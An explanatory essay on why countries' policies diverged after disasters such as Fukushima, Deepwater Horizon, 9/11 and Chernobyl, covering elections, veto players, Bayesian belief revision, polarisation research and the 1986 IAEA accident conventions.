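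There is some direct evidence that ministers had these elections in mind. According to leaked minutes of a meeting on 14 March, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industry leaders that the coming elections put politicians under pressure and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. Brüderle said the minutes were wrong.

The Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg despite the moratorium, but the government then went further. On 30 June parliament passed the permanent phase-out by 513 votes to 79, with the Greens and Social Democrats in favour. The law came into force in August.

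Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, examined whether the reversal helped the government. In six online surveys of about 1,000 people each, respondents placed themselves on a scale from −5 (close all reactors immediately) to +5 (build more). The average was −1.02 in mid-2010 and fell below −2 after the accident. Supporters of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party moved furthest, from a favourable average to an unfavourable one.

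In a telephone survey in May 2011, 72 percent of German respondents said the government's change of course was not credible. About 60 percent of Christian Democratic supporters found it credible, compared with about 12 percent of opposition supporters. Meyer and Schoen simulated what would have happened if voters had still placed the party where they did in 2010. Its supporters would have been about 3.9 points away from it on a scale ten points long. They conclude that the government gained no votes by changing course but avoided losing many.

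This is plausible, but the simulation treats the supporters' new opinions as fixed. The March survey did not ask about nuclear power until 14 March, the day of Merkel's announcement, so loyal supporters may have been following the chancellor as well as reacting to the accident. If Merkel had defended the reactors, some supporters might have done so too, and the party would have lost fewer votes than the simulation implies.

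Elections probably explain the speed of the German decision better than its direction. The historian Uekoetter (2012) notes that Germany's nuclear industry had been declining for more than thirty years before Fukushima, and he therefore rejects the idea that the disaster ended nuclear energy there. No German company had started building a reactor since 1982.

### France and Italy

The French Greens were much weaker in parliament than the German Greens. France elects its National Assembly in single-member districts with two rounds of voting, which makes it hard for a small party to win seats without a larger ally. The French Greens won four of 577 seats in 2007, while the German Greens won 68 of 622 in 2009 under a proportional system. The French movement was also small. Hoffman and Durlak report protests of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 people between March and November 2011, which the mainstream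 media largely ignored.

Chien adds that the setting for political debate about Fukushima varied by country. In Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy, politicians argued about it in election campaigns and referendums. French President Nicolas Sarkozy, who chaired both the G8 and the G20 that year, took it to international meetings on safety standards, where nobody would vote on French reactors. The choice of setting may have resulted from the balance of power as much as it influenced the outcome. Sarkozy could keep the subject out of domestic politics partly because no strong party was pushing to debate it there.

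That changed as the presidential election approached. In November 2011 the Socialists, who wanted Green support, made a pact with the Greens that set a target of 50 percent nuclear electricity by 2025. François Hollande adopted the target and won the presidency the following May. The election therefore affected French policy, but it took more than a year to do so, and later governments dropped the target.

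Opponents of nuclear power had started the process for Italy's referendum before the Fukushima accident. An opposition party, Italy of Values, collected the signatures in 2010, and the constitutional court approved the question in January 2011. After the accident, Silvio Berlusconi's government first announced a one-year moratorium, then repealed most of its own nuclear plan, hoping to make the vote unnecessary. Berlusconi said the aim was to let the public calm down. Italy's highest court of appeal ruled that the vote should go ahead.

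A vote to repeal a law was binding only if more than half of the electorate took part, and every such referendum from 1997 to 2009 had failed this test. In June 2011 turnout was about 55 percent. Since supporters of nuclear power could hope to defeat the proposal by staying at home, the 94 percent vote exaggerates the opposition. As a share of all registered voters, it was

0.94 × 0.55 ≈ 52 percent.

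Fukushima may well have made the difference between a valid referendum and an invalid one. But Italians also voted that day on privatising water services and on a law that helped Berlusconi avoid trial. Berlusconi was already unpopular, and Chien cites a 2010 poll in which only 28 percent wanted the government to finish its term.

*Fukushima and Democracy*, an editorial from the French research institute Ifri, attributes the German and Italian decisions to politicians giving way to public emotion stirred up by the media. Emotion surely contributed, but this account leaves out the German law of 2002 and the Italian signatures of 2010. It also makes the Italian government sound more willing than it was.

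### Protest, public opinion and allies

In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) examined when protest leads to new policy, using 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013. They combined national news agency reports, opinion surveys, records of legislation and parliamentary debate, and newspaper editorials. This let them study the step from the accident to public mobilisation separately from the step from mobilisation to policy.

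They suggest that a disaster is more likely to set off intense protest if opponents can attach it to an existing dispute and use existing organisations. They also suggest that intense protest is more likely to change policy when it is in line with public opinion and major political allies back it. Germany had all of these conditions in March 2011. France had an old dispute and some organisations, but no major party sided with the protesters until the Socialists made their pact with the Greens.

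Bernardi and colleagues offer these as hypotheses for future research. They developed them from the 12 countries, so those countries can't also be used to test them. Researchers would have to measure protest, opinion and alliances in new cases without knowing the outcome, and then see whether the predicted countries changed their policies. They would also have to define "major" allies in advance, or they could always find that a failed movement's allies were too minor. And parties may join a movement because it is already winning, in which case their support is partly a result of its success.

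Japan shows how a large movement can fail when it lacks a strong ally. All of the country's reactors were offline in May 2012, and protesters at huge rallies demanded that they stay offline. Sung Chull Kim (2013) notes that the government nevertheless restarted the Oi plant in June, and judges that the rallies had only a limited impact. The ruling Democratic Party adopted a nuclear phase-out that September but was unpopular for many other reasons. According to *Nuclear Policy and Regulation in Japan after Fukushima* (2015), public feeling against nuclear power was not enough to affect the outcome of the December election.

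The voting system also hurt Japan's anti-nuclear movement. Several parties critical of nuclear power competed with one another, and the Liberal Democrats, who supported it, won 237 of the 300 single-member districts with 43 percent of the vote. *A New Wave Against the Rock*, an essay on the movement, compares it with Occupy Wall Street and the occupation of Madrid's Puerta del Sol, which also drew crowds but had no comparable effect on elections.

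In Taiwan the anti-nuclear movement did have a major ally, but that ally first had to win an election. Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party promised to end nuclear power by 2025 and lost the presidential election of January 2012. In March 2013 more than 200,000 people demonstrated against the unfinished Lungmen plant, and in polls between 58 and 69 percent of people opposed it. The government halted construction the next year. Tsai won the presidency in 2016, and Taiwan's last reactor closed in 2025. This fits the second hypothesis, but it is a single case with a known outcome.

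### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy, such as a second chamber of parliament or a party that a coalition cannot govern without. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory on this idea. In its simplest form, each player has an ideal policy and accepts any proposal that is closer to it than the present policy is. If the present policy is *q* and a player's ideal is *x*, the player accepts anything between *q* and 2*x* − *q*. A proposal can pass only if it is in every player's range.

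Suppose a country gets 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, and three players have to agree on any new target.

| Player | Ideal share | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| President | 50% | 25–75% |
| Senate | 70% | 65–75% |
| Coalition partner | 80% | 75–85% |

Only the present 75 percent is acceptable to all three. If an accident lowers the president's ideal to 20 percent, nothing changes. But if it lowers the coalition partner's ideal from 80 to 60 percent, the partner accepts anything from 45 to 75, and all three can agree on a cut to as low as 65 percent. A disaster therefore leads to change only if it changes the mind of whoever is blocking it.

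After Fukushima, Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power, despite having a five-party cabinet, a two-chamber parliament and frequent referendums. France, where a president with a parliamentary majority meets few obstacles, kept its nuclear policy. This seems to be the opposite of what theory predicts, since countries with more veto players should change less, other things being equal.

Building a reactor requires consent, so people with a veto can stop nuclear power by refusing new reactors. Swiss voters could have called a referendum on any new one, so after the Fukushima accident a cabinet that wanted to replace its reactors had good reason to expect defeat. Italy had no reactors, and its voters blocked a plan to build some. It is much harder for a government to close working reactors when someone with a veto objects.

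Germany did decide to close working reactors, and the theory fits there in another way. The governing parties were the ones that had blocked a phase-out, and the Christian Democrats' supporters changed their minds more than anyone else. Once those parties changed position, nobody with a veto still defended the extension.

Fabio Franchino, whose own research is about public attitudes, names electoral pressure, disputes within governments, referendums and local intervention as the political causes of Europe's varied nuclear policies. Counting veto players covers only some of these causes. It also explains little unless we know what each player wants, and if researchers infer these preferences from the players' votes, the theory will appear to explain every vote.

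### Offshore oil in the United States and Norway

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, compares how industrial democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Readers can use its chapters on offshore oil to check whether the same kinds of explanation work outside nuclear power.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in American history. Within a month the government announced it would break up the Minerals Management Service, an agency of about 1,600 people that leased offshore sites, regulated drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. Critics thought the agency was too close to the industry. In the chapter *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan finds that the break-up made little difference to how staff in leasing,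 regulation and revenue collection worked with one another.

Carrigan also shows that the spill held attention only briefly. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* printed 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and over 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. Opinion polls and congressional hearings followed a similar pattern.

| Measure | Before the spill | During 2010 | Afterwards |
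|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of energy production over the environment as the public's priority | 7 points (March 2010) | −16 points (May) | 9 points (March 2011) |
| Congressional hearings dealing with offshore regulation | 1 in 14 years (1996–2009) | 13 | 7 in 2011, 3 in 2012 |

The House of Representatives passed a bill on offshore drilling in July 2010, by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. The reform that did happen was an agency reshuffle, perhaps because it didn't need a vote in Congress. Carrigan suggests that a mostly symbolic response can be useful, because it satisfies the demand for action without committing the government to a policy that the public will soon stop wanting. This assumes that the public's calmer preferences are its true ones. Someone who thinks people underestimated the danger before the spill would call the delay a missed opportunity.

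The break-up is also an exception to Kingdon's idea that a disaster revives old proposals. Reformers had been discussing the agency for years, but they wanted to bring its functions closer together to improve revenue collection, and the government separated them instead.

Norway's formative disaster came in March 1980, when the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized in the North Sea, killing 123 people. The investigation drew attention to unclear boundaries between government agencies, according to *Early years*, a history by Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator. In June 1985 one of those agencies, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, became the lead regulator for offshore operations. It had begun to change its methods before the disaster. Its 1979 guidelines made companies responsible for their own safety systems and moved inspectors away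 from checking technical details.

The Norwegian reform took five years, and the American one took weeks. Specialists on the Norwegian system attribute its steadier response to regular cooperation. The researcher Preben Lindøe, quoted on the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy, says that after an accident in Norway the parties meet to find weaknesses in systems and routines instead of looking for scapegoats, and that the situation in the United States is nearly the opposite. In Havtil's *Balancing trust and authority*, Lindøe's co-author Ole Andreas Engen similarly says that American regulators rely on detailed rules, fines, surprise inspections and lawsuits, while Norwegian regulators set goals and trust companies to meet them.

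This comparison is weaker than the nuclear one because the two countries were responding to different disasters thirty years apart. Norway's killed over a hundred workers, while the American Deepwater Horizon accident is known mainly for its oil spill. Much of the praise for the Norwegian model also comes from people close to it, and Engen acknowledges that it has critics. Norway's response to Deepwater Horizon is better evidence. Its regulator studied the accident and in 2011 published recommendations for the Norwegian industry, although Norway had suffered no harm.

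National institutions don't fully explain the American response either. The United States had the same constitution in 1990, when years of earlier work on liability helped Congress pass the Oil Pollution Act after a much smaller spill.

### Germany and Japan after 11 September 2001

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein has compared reactions to the attacks of September 2001. He writes in his working paper *Sonderbare Sonderwege* that large events in world politics are the closest thing researchers have to a natural experiment, because many countries experience them together.

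Katzenstein (2003), in *Same War—Different Views*, chose Germany and Japan because they should have been among the countries most likely to follow the United States in its war on terrorism. Both had lost the Second World War, been occupied by the United States and become its close ally. Yet their counterterrorism policies differed from America's and from each other's. Katzenstein attributes this to differences in how the countries see themselves and in their institutional practices. He thinks these mattered more than they had during the Cold War, when the pressure of the international system kept allies closer together.

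Earlier experience partly explains why the United States, Germany and Japan responded differently to the September 11 attacks. Katzenstein writes in *September 11 in Comparative Perspective* (2002) that the attacks were a turning point for Americans, while Germans and Japanese had a sense of déjà vu. Germany and Japan had both experienced domestic terrorism in the 1970s and 1980s and had treated it mainly as a police matter. There was broad agreement in both countries that war was not a suitable response.

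Both governments still acted quickly. Before the attacks, German law did not forbid membership of a foreign terrorist organisation, and it limited the investigation of religious groups. The Washington Institute's *German and US Counterterrorism Efforts* describes new laws that removed such barriers, the first of them that autumn. Germany also offered troops for the American-led operation, but Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to tie the decision to a vote of confidence to keep the support of his junior coalition partner, the Greens. He won by 336 to 326, two votes more than he needed. By the end of October, Japan passed a special law that let its navy refuel allied ships in the Indian Ocean but kept it out of combat, as its pacifist constitution was generally thought to require.

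The United States responded differently partly because the attackers struck American cities. Comparing Germany with Japan reduces the effect of proximity but does not remove it, because several of the hijackers had lived in Hamburg, which gave German officials a particular reason to change their laws. "Self-conceptions" are also hard to measure separately from the policies they are meant to explain. Institutional practices are easier to check, because the police methods of the 1970s and Japan's constitution existed long before the attacks.

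Germany's record is also a reason not to sort countries into those that overreact and those that stay calm. Germany closed reactors because of an accident 9,000 kilometres away, but it was much more reluctant than the United States to go to war over terrorism. In both cases, German politicians largely drew on policies and habits they already had.

### Governments without competitive elections

If voters cannot remove a government, something other than fear of losing an election must make it act, and there is little research on what that is. The countries studied by Chien, the 12 studied by Bernardi and colleagues, and those in *Policy Shock* are all democracies, so these studies cannot show whether elections are necessary for a strong response. The 90-country study of nuclear policy included other kinds of government and found that more accountable countries changed their policies less, which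 suggests that elections are not necessary.

China froze approvals of new reactors and tightened its rules after Fukushima without any electoral pressure. Regulators' own worries may have been enough, since the country was building reactors faster than it could train inspectors. Local governments can also block projects without a formal veto. In 2012 officials in Wangjiang county, Anhui province, publicly opposed a reactor planned across the Yangtze in Jiangxi. That October the central government ruled out inland reactors until at least 2015. In 2013 the city of Jiangmen cancelled a uranium-processing plant within days of a street protest.

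These cases show that Chinese authorities sometimes give way, but not how often. Foreign researchers are much more likely to hear of a protest that stopped a project than of one that the police prevented.

Censorship also shapes the response, because it can let officials delay telling the public about a disaster. Soviet authorities announced the Chernobyl accident more than two days after it happened, by which time Swedish monitoring stations had detected the fallout. Large anti-nuclear movements appeared in several Soviet republics only in the later 1980s, as censorship eased. In August 1990, five months after Ukraine's first competitive elections, its parliament voted to stop building reactors. It lifted the ban in 1993, during a severe energy shortage.

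## Why do prior beliefs lead people to different lessons from one event?

People form different opinions of the same accident partly because they already disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and a single event is seldom strong enough evidence to end the disagreement. Elections, parties and vetoes do not explain these differences of opinion, but they affect whose opinion counts.

### A simple model

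Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how a consistent reasoner should revise a belief after seeing new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. The rule is

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real. If the ratio is 1, the event is equally probable either way and should change nobody's mind. If it is below 1, the event should make people think the danger is less likely to be real.

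Suppose two countries hear of an accident with a new technology. Before the accident, country A put the probability that the technology is dangerous at 50 percent, and country B put it at 5 percent. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Likelihood ratio of the accident | A's belief afterwards | B's belief afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| 5 | 83% | 21% | 62.5 points |
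| 19 | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 15 points |

With a ratio of 5, both countries become more worried, but their beliefs move further apart. With a ratio of 100, they nearly agree, because A was already close to certain and B had much further to move. For these starting beliefs, the gap widens at any ratio between 1 and 19 and narrows at any higher ratio.

More generally, if the starting odds are *a* and *b*, the gap returns to its original size when the ratio is 1/(*ab*). If the two countries had started at 50 and 90 percent, any evidence of danger would have brought their estimates closer together. Moderately strong evidence therefore divides people most when at least one side had thought the danger very unlikely.

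Whether A's and B's beliefs converge or diverge also depends on how the gap between them is measured. A's odds are 19 times B's both before and after the accident, whatever the likelihood ratio, so comparing their odds shows neither convergence nor divergence.

Beliefs affect policy only when they are strong enough to justify the cost of acting. If precautions cost 1 billion and would prevent a loss of 5 billion should the danger be real, they are worth taking when the probability of the danger is above 20 percent. Before the accident, only A acts. After an accident with a ratio of 5, B's belief rises just above 20 percent, so B acts too. A and B now follow the same policy, even though their beliefs are further apart than before.

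If the precautions cost 3 billion, the threshold is 60 percent. Neither country acts before the accident and only A acts after it, so the same change in beliefs makes their policies diverge. A country that depends heavily on a technology will usually face a higher cost, as France did with its reactors. Inaction is therefore hard to interpret, because a government may think the danger is small or the remedy is too expensive.

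Now suppose the accident happened in A, and B blames A's carelessness. If B thinks careless operators have such accidents equally often whether or not the technology is dangerous, the ratio for B is 1, so B's estimate stays at 5 percent while A's rises to 83 percent. Much symbolic distancing relies on this reasoning.

B does not have to be sure that A was careless. Suppose that a careless operator has a 10 percent chance of an accident in either case, while a careful one has a 5 percent chance if the technology is dangerous and a 1 percent chance if it is not. If B thinks A's operator is as likely to be careless as careful, the ratio is

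(0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5%) ÷ (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%) ≈ 1.4,

and B's belief rises only from 5 to 6.7 percent. A suspicion of carelessness is enough to remove most of the evidence.

B doubtfully assumes that carelessness has nothing to do with danger. A technology that causes a disaster whenever somebody is careless is dangerous in the ordinary sense, and B may have careless operators too. B can be right about whether the technology is dangerous when operated carefully and still be wrong about whether the accident could happen in B.

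### Reading about a near miss

The same accident can worry one person and reassure another, whereas the model so far only allows it to worry people or leave them unmoved. Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. One account described a real, safely contained breakdown at a nuclear plant. After reading it, supporters of nuclear power were more certain that it was safe, and opponents were more certain that it was not. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, and opponents on the breakdown having happened at all.

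Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that such results, which psychologists have often treated as proof of bias, can occur without it. Two people can correctly revise their beliefs in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact about which they hold different beliefs, but not if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

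The simplest example is an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is. Both reason sensibly from what they believe, although one of them is mistaken about who is playing white.

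Jern and colleagues suggest that Plous's supporters may have expected any plant to have breakdowns and judged it by whether it contained them, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant would almost never have breakdowns. In an invented example, both sides agree that a safe plant contains 90 percent of its breakdowns and an unsafe one 30 percent, and that an unsafe plant has a 10 percent chance of a breakdown in a given year. They disagree only about a safe plant's chance of a breakdown that year, which the supporter puts at 10 percent and the opponent at 1 percent.

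| | Chance of a contained breakdown at a safe plant | Chance at an unsafe plant | Likelihood ratio for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 10% × 90% = 9% | 10% × 30% = 3% | 0.33 |
| Opponent | 1% × 90% = 0.9% | 10% × 30% = 3% | 3.3 |

The same report cuts the supporter's estimated odds of danger to a third and more than triples the opponent's. If this is why they disagree, records of how often well-run plants break down might resolve the disagreement, but more argument about the accident will not.

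Jern and colleagues do not claim that Plous's participants reasoned like this. They tested the general idea on 417 people, who had to judge which of two classes of disease a patient had. Each class contained two diseases, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, the first result indicated the most common of the four diseases, which was in the more likely class, and the second indicated the rarest, which was in the other class. A good reasoner would dismiss the second result as a probable error and become more certain that the disease was in the more likely class.

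Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent became more certain, compared with 22 percent in a control version where the tests could not be told apart in this way. The difference was in the predicted direction, but most participants still did not become more certain. Among those not asked the extra question, the most common response was to become less certain.

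Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 Americans. Participants again became more certain more often than the control group did (45 percent against 31 percent), but average certainty hardly differed between the groups. When the evidence called for less certainty, people became clearly less certain. The participants behaved most like a reasoner who can keep only two explanations in mind at once, and such a reasoner polarises less than an ideal one.

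In a second experiment, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues told half the participants that one of the two explanations for a local problem would lead to higher taxes for them. This gave those participants a reason to prefer the other explanation, but it had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs. When the problem was an acidic lake or acidic soil, liberals and moderates were more inclined from the start to think human activity was the cause. In this case, political differences affected people's starting beliefs more clearly than their use of new evidence.

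### How often do people move in opposite directions?

The best-known demonstration of polarisation is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both sides then reported that their original views had grown stronger. But the experiment relied on people's own reports of how much their views had changed, and it had no comparison group because everyone read the same mix of evidence.

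*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) improved the design. It recorded the views of 683 people, then randomly assigned each of them two reports on whether the death penalty deters crime. Each report was for, against or inconclusive. People given two reports in favour believed in deterrence more than people given two against, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was nearly the same among supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

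Guess and Coppock also ran two similar experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of their 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 were statistically significant. The evidence on gun control had little effect on either side's preferred policies, perhaps because the experiment took place within two weeks of the Orlando nightclub shooting of June 2016, when people had already heard most of the arguments. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can also hide a minority who moved away from the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that genuine polarisation occurs after mixed evidence but is infrequent.

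Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the finding to many other issues. Opposing groups usually shift their views in the same direction and by about the same amount, so they still disagree afterwards. This resembles the simple model, in which A and B apply the same likelihood ratio to different starting beliefs. Lasting disagreement is therefore poor evidence that either side has ignored the facts.

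These results are compatible with Plous's. A study finding that executions deter crime clearly supports one side, whereas a contained breakdown can reasonably support either. Many focusing events are more like the breakdown. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* attributes the fairly mild public reaction partly to this ambiguity. It also notes that opinion had turned before the accident. In October 1978, a Harris poll found 56 percent of Americans against a nuclear plant in their community and 35 percent in favour.

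People can also disagree about whether to trust the source of the evidence, and this may vary by country. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), Cook and Lewandowsky told samples of Australians and Americans that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet. In Australia, this increased acceptance of human-caused warming more among supporters of free markets than among opponents. In the United States, it reduced acceptance among strong supporters of free markets. Using a model fitted to the data, Cook and Lewandowsky attributed this reduction to a small number of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists. People who suspect scientists of colluding may see their agreement as further evidence of it.

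None of this excuses a person who finds confirmation in every event. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions, people cannot expect future evidence to push them in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved already. Suppose that a supporter is 80 percent sure that reactors are safe, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the plant will contain the next breakdown. If a contained breakdown would raise this confidence to 85 percent, an uncontained one has to lower it to 35 percent, since

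0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%.

A government that grows slightly more confident after each contained accident should therefore lose most of that confidence after an uncontained one. It could show that it was reasoning consistently by saying in advance what kind of accident would change its mind. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard assumptions.

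### Starting beliefs in 41 countries

A study by Latré and colleagues at the University of Antwerp bears on whether countries differed more in their starting beliefs or in how they used the new evidence after Fukushima, although they designed it to test something slightly different. Across countries as varied as Iceland, Cameroon and Vietnam, they estimated how each national characteristic was related to support for nuclear power before the accident and to the change in support afterwards.

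| National characteristic | Support before the accident | Fall in support after it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to Japan | Higher | Larger, but not once the analysis leaves out Japan's neighbours |
| Has nuclear power | Higher | No significant difference |
| Was building new reactors | Higher | Larger, but not once the analysis leaves out China and Russia |
| Freer press | Lower | No significant difference |

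These characteristics predicted a country's initial public opinion much better than how much that opinion changed. Even the larger fall in support in countries building reactors disappeared when Latré and colleagues used all four of the poll's answers, from strongly in favour to strongly opposed, instead of dividing people into supporters and opponents. Errors in people's memories of their earlier opinions affect both columns.

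The results fit Coppock's parallel movement fairly well, but Asia is an exception. Support fell more in China and South Korea than its high starting level alone can explain, as converting the figures to odds shows. Across all 41 countries, support fell from 51 to 46.5 percent, which cut the odds that a person favoured nuclear power by about a sixth. It fell from 84 to 70 percent in China and from 87 to 75 percent in South Korea, cutting the odds by more than half in each country. People there seem to have treated the accident as much stronger evidence against nuclear power.

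Within countries, support fell more among educated people than among those with little schooling, and slightly more among older people. Latré and colleagues suggest that older people may have remembered Chernobyl.

American polls show how worry about nuclear power can rise while overall opinion of its safety barely changes. Days after the Fukushima accident, seven in ten Americans told Gallup (2011) that they were more concerned about a nuclear disaster in the United States. Later that month, a clear majority still called American plants safe, about the same share as had called nuclear plants safe in 2009. Someone whose estimate of the danger rises from 5 to 15 percent will worry more but may still think the plants are safe enough.

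### Causal stories

Very few people can work out a likelihood ratio for a reactor accident, so most rely on others to explain what caused it. That explanation largely determines what they think the accident implies for other reactors.

The political scientist Deborah Stone calls such explanations causal stories. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), Stone argues that political actors compete to get their account of a harm accepted, because the account assigns blame and justifies a remedy. A misfortune calls for sympathy if nobody could have prevented it, and for government action if somebody caused it. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists Stone's four categories as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. For disasters involving technology, it is useful to compare stories of accident, negligence and inherent flaw.

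| Story | Version told about Fukushima | Likelihood ratio for another country | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | An extraordinary wave overwhelmed the plant | Near 1 if the country has no such waves | Relief for victims, better sea walls |
| Negligence | The operator and regulator ignored warnings | Near 1 if people trust their own regulator | Punishment, new managers, stricter inspection |
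| Inherent flaw | Every reactor needs cooling, and nobody can foresee every way of losing it | Well above 1 | A different design, or closure |

A leader who tells one of these stories in effect tells people how much to change their minds. The German government moved from the first story towards the third when Merkel stopped talking about earthquakes and started talking about what could happen even in a highly developed country.

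The same explanation of a disaster can have opposite effects at home and abroad. In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made, and its chairman wrote that it was "made in Japan", with roots in the country's culture. This gave Japanese readers a reason to reform their institutions, but it also made it easier for foreign readers to see the accident as irrelevant to their own countries.

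People may also find stories of human error too easy to believe. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents*, a paper from Stanford's business school, reports three studies of how people imagine an accident could have been avoided. They tend to imagine a person acting differently rather than the machinery being different. They then choose narrow remedies, such as replacing staff, that do not change the technology or the organisation.

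Evidence can still change which explanation of a disaster people accept. In August 1986 Soviet officials told an international meeting in Vienna that Chernobyl's operators had caused the explosion by breaking the rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted this. In 1992 the advisers revised their report and put much more weight on the reactor's design. Operators of the same type of reactor had good reason to prefer the first explanation, because the second meant that stricter discipline would not make their own plants safe.

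It is less certain that leaders can impose a story about an event. Support for nuclear power fell substantially after Fukushima even in China and Russia, where the press was among the least free in the sample and leaders should have found it easier to impose one. But Latré and colleagues warn that press freedom is a crude measure of how the media presented the accident, and two countries are too few to settle the question.

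Evidence from party politics suggests that leaders do have some influence. Guess and Coppock distinguish their results from studies of party cues, in which people learn a party's position on a policy. Such cues can move the party's supporters and opponents in opposite directions, which evidence alone seldom does. An accident could therefore divide people whose views would have shifted in the same direction if nobody had told them their party's position.

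### A country is not one person

The model treats each country as having a single set of beliefs, but most disagreement is within countries. In the data Latré and colleagues used, only about a fifth of the variation in support for nuclear power was between countries.

The average belief in a country can shift less after an accident if people were divided beforehand. Suppose that everybody in one country puts the danger at 50 percent, while in another half the people say 5 percent and half say 95, so the averages are the same. After an accident with a likelihood ratio of 5, everyone in the first country is at 83 percent. In the second, the sceptics rise to 21 percent and the worried to 99, so the average is only 60. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the second country had dismissed the accident, although everyone in both countries had treated it as equally strong evidence.

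Poll percentages have a similar problem. A fall in support shows how many people changed sides, which depends on how many were undecided beforehand as well as on how strong the evidence seemed. The comparison of odds in Asia and elsewhere also has this problem, so it gives only a rough idea of how people weighed the accident.

The beliefs that matter for policy may also belong to very few people, such as those with a veto, and ministers may act on what they expect voters to think in a year. Political scientists still have no standard way to link theories of how individuals think to theories of how policy changes, and *Connecting models of the individual and policy change processes* (Millar, Lesch and White, 2018) proposes a research agenda for doing so.

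The model can explain any outcome if researchers choose its numbers after seeing the outcome. A country that does nothing may have had a low starting belief, a low likelihood ratio or a high threshold for action. Researchers can test the model only if they measure at least some of these independently, for example by asking officials before an accident how likely they think one is and what they would conclude if one happened.

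## When have disasters made countries' policies more alike?

After the Chernobyl accident, which helped to close Italy's reactors, France kept its own running. But the accident also led governments on both sides of the Cold War to adopt two binding treaties on nuclear accidents within five months, which is unusually fast for international law.

Whether a disaster leads countries to adopt similar policies depends partly on the kind of policy. Countries can agree to warn one another of accidents, to follow common technical standards, or to give up a technology altogether. Warnings are the easiest to agree on. Even governments that disagree about whether reactors are safe want to hear about an accident in a neighboring country, so they don't have to resolve that disagreement first.

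### The Chernobyl conventions

No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours when the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Closing this gap fell to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May its board called for experts to draft two conventions. According to Watanabe's 1987 overview in the agency's bulletin, *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries finished the drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. On 26 September, 94 delegations adopted them by consensus.

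The first treaty, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, requires a country that has an accident to "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country the radiation may reach. The country must then promptly share the information others need to protect their people, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of radioactive material, and the weather forecast.

This duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed a border or may do so, and could affect safety in another country. A serious weakness is that the country with the accident is the first to judge whether these conditions are met. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said the delay in April occurred because officials did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the same officials might have thought the new treaty did not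 apply. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. Officials would find that test harder to misjudge because they would know whether they had taken such measures, such as evacuating a town. The conference postponed discussion of the proposal.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to be harmful, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report anything.

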